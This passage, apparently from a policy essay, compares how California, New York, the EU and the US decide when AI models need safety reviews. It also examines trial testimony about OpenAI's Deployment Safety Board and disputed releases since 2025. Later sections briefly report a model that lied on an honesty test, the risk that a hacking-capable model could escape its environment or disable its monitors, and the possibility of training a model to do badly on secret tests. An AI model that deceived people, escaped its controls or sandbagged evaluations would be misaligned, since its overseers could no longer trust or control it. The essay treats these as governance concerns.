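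More importantly, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and the department can adopt rules as needed, a general power that California's agency lacks. New York could therefore define "substantially modified" by regulation, and a company's own reading would no longer settle what the term means. Large developers must also file a statement with the department before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state, keep it current, and contribute to the office's costs. A developer that wants to report on internal use on a schedule other than every three months needs the department's agreement.

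New York also has a better rule for when a deadline starts. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company can't postpone the deadline by delaying the determination, as it could under Anthropic's rule for internal models. New York's legislature did not take the same approach to modified models, where it would have been just as useful.

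The amendments also weakened the law in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final act omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Congress may override both state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft bill in September 2026. The bill would displace state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

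### The European Union presumes that large models are risky

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

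When it notifies the Commission, a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

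This reverses the usual position, in which a developer can exempt a model by saying nothing. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold must argue for an exemption in writing, to an official who has no interest in the launch date. If the developer says nothing, it is in breach, and a count of the operations used to train the model can show this.

Compute is an imperfect measure, and developers can plan their training to stay below a threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) recommends using compute as a first screen and adding capability tests. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if the Commission hears about them. The duties also depend largely on a model being on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

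These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is many times California's maximum fine.

### When a changed model needs a new European report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses whether a model's latest version needs a fresh assessment, which is a separate question from whether the model poses systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

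Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in capability from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. It also updates the report every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions that OpenAI carried over into its Frontier Governance Framework.

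The code lets a company do without independent outside evaluators and skip the six-monthly update if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has been through a full assessment. To qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause serious harm, or know of any change in design, behaviour or safeguards likely to raise the risk. The new model's scores on suitable quick benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.

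This is a much better test than "substantially modified". Before claiming the exemption, a company has to run benchmarks and compare the scores with those of a model that reviewers examined, so six increases of 4 percent can't each pass as minor. But the company still chooses the benchmarks and decides which risks it can foresee. A team that wanted the lighter route could choose tests on which the new model did no better.

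### Article 6(3) lets providers exempt themselves

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, which are listed in an annex. A system with a listed use is normally "high-risk", which means its provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. Article 6(3) allows a provider to decide that its own system isn't high-risk, even if its use is listed.

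The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such exemption, and every system with a listed use counted as high-risk. In 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament's version of June 2023 would have exempted systems that posed no significant risk, but the provider would have had to send its reasoning to a national authority, which could object within three months. In the final text of 2024, the negotiators kept the exemption and dropped the notification requirement.

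Lawmakers narrowed the grounds for treating a system as not high-risk. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already done, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

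More than a hundred civil society organisations campaigned against the exemption in 2023. They argued that it left the decision to the companies that would benefit, and that providers would interpret the same wording differently. The Parliament's legal service also criticised a draft for creating legal uncertainty. Supporters replied that without a filter the Act would impose heavy duties on trivial software, such as a tool that sorts job applications by file type. That is a fair reason for an exemption, but it doesn't explain why providers should decide whether their own systems qualify.

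The Act addresses the objection by requiring a record. Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database, with the condition it relies on and a short summary of its reasons. Most entries will be public. Company frameworks mostly lack such a record of exemptions. An authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

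In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. It would have abolished registration for providers that exempt themselves. They would have had to show their assessments to an authority only on request, and an authority would have had little reason to ask about a system it didn't know existed. The Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion. The regulation that the Council adopted in June 2026 changes the registration requirement, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records, but these providers must still register.

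They don't have to do so yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules that were due to apply in August 2026. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to systems with listed uses from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2028. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on which systems are high-risk by February 2026, but the classification guidelines were still a draft in July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Nobody can therefore say yet how often providers will exempt themselves or how often authorities will disagree.

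### Washington selects the models, if companies volunteer

No US federal law requires a safety review before release, but since 2026 the government has tested models by agreement. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what the models can do.

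An executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second arrangement. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that developers keep control over when they release models to the public.

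The company therefore decides whether to come forward, and an official then decides whether the model is covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian regulator. The NSA's director knows a great deal about cyberattacks and, unlike a chief executive, loses nothing if a launch is late. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered on that ground.

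Developers also don't know what the threshold is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. De Mooy argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, as it has long done for encryption and computer hardware under export controls.

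How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is also disputed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for nineteen days. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and wrote that it was doing so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank that firmly opposes the administration. Conner wrote both this article and the one in October, so they are not independent. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence, and it shows that the government could change a launch without any published finding that the model was covered.

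### One fine-tuned model under each regime

Suppose Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has been through a full review. Its developer, which has $2 billion in revenue, now uses another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the same network further on programming. It calls the result Heron Code, which programs noticeably better than Heron. The developer wants to sell Heron Code in California, New York and Europe, and a European software company wants to use it in a tool that ranks job applicants.

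| Regime | Who makes the first ruling | Who can check it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, by its own published criteria | The Attorney General, in court | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, unless the regulator writes a definition | The Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can seek penalties | Starts January 1, 2027 |
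| EU, systemic risk and Code of Practice | The developer, using the code's comparison with a reference model | The AI Office | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU, Article 6(3) | The software company | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 |
| US federal testing | The developer decides whether to ask; the NSA's director sets the threshold | No appeal in the order | Operating, with unpublished criteria |

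In California, the compute test doesn't settle whether Heron Code needs a review, because Heron was already over the threshold and Heron Code is further above it. The answer depends on whether the model is "substantially modified" under the developer's own framework. If the framework refers to significant gains in general capability, the product team can argue that Heron Code is better at only one thing. No one has to tell the state about that decision, although outsiders can see that a model has gone on sale without a report. The vetoed SB 1047 would have clearly covered Heron Code, because its additional training used 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the bill's threshold was 3 × 10²⁵. The answer in New York will be the same as in California until the state's regulator writes a definition.

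The European developer's duties are clearer. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat later training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so the developer doesn't have to submit a second notification for Heron Code. But it must update the Model Report before Heron Code goes on sale if the extra training has materially changed the model's capabilities. The developer could claim that Heron Code is similarly safe to Heron, but not if Heron Code scores higher on a benchmark relevant to cyberattacks. This is the only one of these regimes in which a test result could override a product manager's confident judgment that the model was just an update.

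The result would be different if a customer had done the fine-tuning. The same guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning Heron Code took a fifth, so the customer could sell an identical model in Europe without having to provide a Model Report, and Heron's developer might not know it existed.

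The amount of training doesn't matter for the hiring tool. The software company might argue that ranking applicants is preparatory work because a manager makes the final choice. That argument would probably fail, since evaluating individuals from their personal data is likely to count as profiling. But the company doesn't have to put the argument in writing until the rules apply.

Heron Code has unusual programming skill, so it is just the kind of model that the Washington order was meant to cover. Its developer can ask the NSA whether the model is covered and risk a delay of up to thirty days, or say nothing and risk the government's displeasure. The developer can't work out the answer in advance because it doesn't know the threshold.

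## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety board in 2022 and 2023

Companies rarely explain a decision to skip a safety review. The most detailed public evidence of how people make such decisions comes from a lawsuit that wasn't about safety reviews. In 2024 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it about $38 million, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Altman's honesty became a central issue at the trial, and Musk's lawyers questioned former directors and executives about three episodes in which Altman had allegedly misled colleagues about safety reviews or kept quiet about a missing one.

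The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and its largest partner, Microsoft, reviewed models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which ousted Altman for five days in November 2023. The DSB was still working out its methods. Helen Toner, one of the directors who ousted Altman, testified that these had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). News reports of the trial don't quote a rule on which models needed DSB review, so it is hard to judge whether exempting a particular model would have been correct.

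Most of the evidence comes from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A deposition is good evidence of what the witness personally saw, heard and did, because a witness who lies risks a perjury charge and the other side's lawyers can ask questions too. It is weaker evidence of what other people thought or said to each other. Lawyers choose the subjects and later the passages the jury sees, so testimony gives little idea of how often something happened. Musk's lawyers, for example, had no reason to ask about models that went through the DSB without trouble.

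*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from the deposition of Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was a director from 2018 to 2023. In one extract, a lawyer describes the incidents that led to Altman's dismissal, including all three that involved the DSB, and McCauley agrees to each in a few words. Her answers are good evidence that the directors held these incidents against Altman, but weaker evidence of the details, because the lawyer supplied them.

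### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner asked for the papers and learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey.

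The sworn evidence is thinner. The lawyer asked McCauley whether one of the incidents was Altman's "representation" that the DSB had approved all three enhancements, and she answered that it was a factor. In that question, the lawyer didn't say the representation was false, though the directors would hardly have held a true one against him. It was Hagey who reported that the DSB had approved only one of the three. The summary doesn't identify the enhancements or explain why Altman would have said all three were approved. He may have known that two were not, or he may have repeated an inaccurate briefing.

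Altman told the directors that the review had taken place and gone well, rather than claiming an exemption from it. This would have had much the same effect on them as an exemption claim, because people who believe a review is finished stop asking about it. But Toner could easily check, because an approval, unlike an exemption, normally leaves a document. When she asked for three approvals and could find only one, she knew something was wrong.

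### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, described the incident in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley also answered yes under oath when the lawyer asked whether Altman's failure to disclose the Indian test was one of the incidents behind his dismissal.

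The account of how McCauley found out comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "just kind of completely ignored".

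The directors learned of the missing review because one employee who knew about it happened to be near a director. The DSB included members from both OpenAI and Microsoft, which may have made a missed review more likely. OpenAI's staff could hold back OpenAI's own launches, but this product belonged to Microsoft, and a joint review works only if both companies wait for it.

People also describe the event differently. The lawyer questioning McCauley called it a "test" that somebody had "released". TechCrunch wrote that Microsoft had "deployed" the model, and Farrow and Marantz wrote that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required review. Under a rule that applies to releases, the choice of word could decide whether a review was due. None of these accounts mentions anyone at Microsoft or OpenAI arguing at the time that a small test was exempt. Possibly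 nobody decided whether a review was required, and the launch went ahead.

Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she told the court that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The precedent matters because a company learns from a review whether the risk is small. If staff may skip the review whenever they feel sure of the answer, they will also skip it when they are sure but wrong. One can reply that a limited test of a fairly safe model was reasonable to exempt, and that delaying it would have gained nothing. But in that case somebody should have made the exemption openly, and the directors should not have had to hear of it from a worried employee.

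Mowshowitz, a commentator, disagrees that the test was harmless. He argues that it had permanent effects because the idea of "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's chatbot, entered the training data of later models. This would be hard to verify.

Nothing in the reports suggests that Campbell took part in the decision about India, so her testimony is more useful for understanding why the incident mattered than how it happened. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the rival company Musk founded. One of them also asked a witness, apparently Campbell, whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, but withdrew the question when Musk's team objected. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the court, thought the question was fair because the witness had seen no decision relevant to Musk's donations.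 That is a good reason to doubt her relevance to Musk's claims, but a much weaker reason to doubt what she said about precedent.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the opinion attributed to the lawyers

The third episode is the only one in which somebody claimed no review was needed. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a cheaper, updated version of GPT-4, so it raised the same question as the imaginary Heron Lite.

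On May 6, 2026, the jury watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer during these events. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account of her testimony. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel in 2021. She found what she called "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that their accounts "were not the same thing". When the lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

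*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which covers the same testimony, credits the *New Yorker* with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. The depositions also support this identification. Musk's side used the name in its question to McCauley, and OpenAI's own lawyer called the dispute "the Turbo matter" while questioning another witness.

What Kwon told Murati is less clear. He may have said that the DSB had to review the model, in which case Altman had reported the opposite of the legal advice. He may have said that he had never given an opinion. Or he may have answered a narrower question, such as whether the contract with Microsoft required a review, and Altman may have turned a limited answer into a general one. An executive in a hurry can do that without meaning to deceive anyone. Murati's "No" is consistent with all three. Because she had spoken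 to both men, her testimony is good evidence that their accounts conflicted, but it can't show what Altman believed when he spoke to her.

### Why it mattered that the ruling was said to be a lawyer's

If Altman had told Murati that he personally thought a review was unnecessary, she could have argued with him about the model, which she presumably knew better than he did. Attributing the ruling to the legal department made it a question of law, which a chief technology officer has no obvious standing to dispute with the general counsel. It also made the decision seem final, since people tend to treat a legal clearance as a fact and plan around it rather than respond to it as they would to a colleague's opinion.

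The claim was easy to make. Altman didn't have to produce a memo, because in-house lawyers often give advice in conversation. Kwon didn't have to do anything, or even know that somebody was using his department's authority. If Murati had accepted what she heard, the model could have skipped its review based on an opinion that its supposed author would not have recognised. Each person involved could then have said that they had relied on someone else.

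Murati needed only to ask Kwon, but she was unusually well placed to do so. As a senior executive, she could approach the general counsel as a colleague, and she already had doubts about Altman. She testified that her concern was about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A product manager two levels further down, without those doubts, would probably have taken the chief executive's word. Checking with Kwon would also have meant implying that the head of the company might be lying, a big risk to take over a review that might turn out to be a formality.

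She also sent the model for review once the two accounts differed, without waiting to find out who was right, which made the disagreement harmless to safety. If she had first asked the two men to agree on an answer, the approaching launch would have put pressure on Kwon to find one that suited everybody.

### Several witnesses with one source

McCauley and Ilya Sutskever also gave sworn evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which at first seems to strongly corroborate Murati's account. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

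At Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him how he knew. The screenshots in that section had all come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and could not remember whether Kwon had been general counsel at the time. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever replied that he had once thought he knew, but his knowledge had been second-hand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

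McCauley's evidence also seems to come from Murati. When asked about GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley said "we saw screenshots to that effect", and these were probably the ones in Sutskever's memo. If so, Murati supplied the screenshots and Sutskever passed them on. The three agree, but Sutskever and McCauley may know only what Murati supplied.

The screenshots could be better evidence than anyone's memory because they date from before the lawsuit. A message from Altman to Murati would establish what he told her, and a message from Kwon might settle the rest. Farrow and Marantz described the memos as an accumulation of alleged deceptions that a reader might dismiss individually, with no single decisive piece of evidence. One allegation they listed was that Altman "dissembles about safety requirements". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) similarly reported, two weeks into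 the trial, that no decisive document had appeared.

Sutskever could have asked Kwon himself, but he testified that speaking to the people he had named in the memo "didn't occur to me" and that he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He fully believed Murati, so he accepted her report of Kwon's opinion much as she might have accepted Altman's, although her report may well have been accurate. Sutskever thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

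Much depends on the reliability of Murati, who now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and, after the directors dismissed him, put her name first on the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner complained that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had seemed uninterested in telling her own team about her part in it.

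This weakens Murati's account of the dismissal more than her account of GPT-4 Turbo. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and that her criticism was "completely management related", so she doesn't seem to have invented a safety scandal to get rid of him. In the GPT-4 Turbo account, she was also describing her own conversation and a check she had made herself. Field mentions a September 2022 document in which Murati complained to Altman about hearing two conflicting things from him. The document doesn't concern the DSB, but it shows that her complaints about inconsistency predate the lawsuit and her rival company.

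### What Altman and OpenAI answered

Altman testified in person on May 12. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying". When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

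These answers concern his character in general. They leave out his version of the conversation with Murati and what Kwon had told him, the two things that would help most. It would be wrong to treat these omissions as an admission, because a witness answers the questions lawyers ask him, and a plaintiff's lawyer may prefer to leave an accusation unanswered.

OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) summarised OpenAI's broader response as saying that Musk was acting out of sour grapes and wanted to damage a competitor. Musk certainly had an interest, since he owned a rival AI business and was seeking the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, along with about $150 billion in damages to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. But his motives have little bearing on whether Murati's account was true. In January, OpenAI had also accused him,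 in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), of publishing "snippets" from Brockman's private journal without their context. That complaint was not about the DSB, but the same caution applies to short extracts from depositions.

Eddy came closer to a direct reply when she asked Sutskever whether he knew that GPT-4 Turbo had "actually" gone through the DSB. Her question suggested a simple defence, that OpenAI had not missed a review. A lawyer's question is not evidence, but Murati's own testimony supports this defence.

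That creates a problem for the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and one of Musk's experts. He testified the day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, and the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported on his testimony. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

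An expert who answers on assumed facts is not vouching for them, and the first assumption is hard to reconcile with Murati's statement that she made sure the model was reviewed. The second assumption doesn't depend on the first, because if Altman did misreport the legal advice, he did so before anyone knew whether Murati would check. Schizer also testified that failing to give directors complete and reliable information was unacceptable. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. When a lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he didn't need to know about it to assess a board's responsibilities.

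### The WilmerHale inquiry

An earlier investigation was better placed to establish what Kwon had said. After Altman returned in November 2023, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to look into his dismissal. Because the investigators worked for the company, they could have asked Kwon what he had said and compared his answer with the DSB's records. They interviewed Sutskever, who testified that he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

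According to Mowshowitz's account of the *New Yorker* article, the inquiry examined only narrow claims of possible criminal conduct. If so, it may never have examined the DSB matter, since misinforming a colleague about an internal review is not normally a crime. OpenAI did not publish a report, and many current and former employees told the magazine that this had shocked them. Altman believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that the continuing questions might require another investigation.

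Witnesses also disagreed about how independent the inquiry was. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his long connection with Altman. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either man. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that her main concern was that the firm had not told the public what had really happened. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but employees without those ties made much the same complaint.

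### A verdict about dates

On May 18, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory and did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

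The jury found that Musk had filed both of his claims against OpenAI and its co-founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, after the statute of limitations had expired. It therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Neither claim was about the DSB, so even a verdict for Musk would not have been a finding that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion.

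CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that the deadline was three years and that OpenAI had argued Musk could not claim for any harm before August 2021. All three DSB episodes happened more than a year after that date, so a finding that Musk waited too long to complain about earlier events has no bearing on them. After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding on the timing of the lawsuit (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

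A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law quoted Gonzalez Rogers as telling the court that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Because the jurors' verdict rested on the deadline, they did not have to decide whether to believe Murati about GPT-4 Turbo.

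## Disputed releases since 2025

The trial testimony about OpenAI's reviews covers events up to 2023. For later releases, outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies publish about their models and what spokespeople tell reporters. In several cases, the report or safeguard a company owed depended on the label it gave the model, such as "experimental".

### Four labels

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and took about three weeks to publish a model card, its version of a system card. Google said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days of the launch, anyone with a free account could use it. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

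OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no plans for a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that the model "is not a frontier model". OpenAI had also said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models, particularly at programming. The exemption was defensible because OpenAI's o3, released two days later with a system card, was more capable overall. But nobody could check the spokesperson's explanation against a definition of "frontier model", and the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI issued the day after the launch didn't include one.

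In both cases the public had no report, but the company may still have run the tests. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has drawn attention to two later cases in which the label affected more than a report. Gallagher describes both on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after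 the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Even if it hadn't, the spokesperson's first answer was poor, because Google's promise covers increases in performance, and a rise from 31 to 85 percent is surely material whichever model produces it.

xAI had an actual number in its rule. In August 2025 it undertook not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it chats. The case also shows the limits of numerical thresholds. xAI had run the test and had a score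 well over the limit, but somebody could still rule that the limit was for other models.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI reviewed the model, but the dispute is about whether the company also had to have safeguards against misalignment, to protect itself from the model while its own staff were using it. A model that is good at hacking might be able to escape the restricted environment it runs in or disable the software that monitors it.

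The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability, the first time it had done so at a launch. OpenAI's three tests covered competition-style hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. On two of the tests it improved little or not at all on its predecessor, doing no better on the puzzles and scoring 90 percent against 87 percent on the web applications. OpenAI wrote that passing all three tests didn't prove that the model was High, but that the company could no longer rule this out.

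Under the Preparedness Framework, a High cyber rating brings requirements for security and for protection against customer misuse and misalignment. OpenAI described its measures for the first two. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording on misalignment was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a long plan without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

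Four passages of OpenAI's framework bear on this reading.

| Part of the framework | Wording | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, description of the risk | A model might defeat OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
| Cybersecurity, required safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
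| Long-range autonomy, "potential response" | Require a misalignment report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category | Either |
| Claims a company can make about a misaligned model | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is the first on the list | The critics' |

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. The safeguards exist to prevent a particular harm, which the framework describes as requiring both capabilities, so applying them to a model with only one would be wasted effort. The safeguards are also labeled "risk-specific" in their heading.

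The rest of the text is harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the framework that each capability threshold has its own safeguards, and the High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention autonomy. If the safeguards were only for autonomous models, there would also have been little reason to list them under cybersecurity, because the entry on long-range autonomy already deals with such models. (OpenAI could answer that this entry lists only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity entry turns one of them into a requirement.)

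I think the last row of the table is the most damaging to OpenAI's case, because it shows where the framework's drafters expected the question of autonomy to come up.

A company that has to protect itself against a misaligned model can argue in its Safeguards Report that the model isn't autonomous enough to do harm. The report then has to set out the evidence, the limitations and the remaining risk, and the SAG decides whether that is good enough. OpenAI used the same argument to claim that no report was due.

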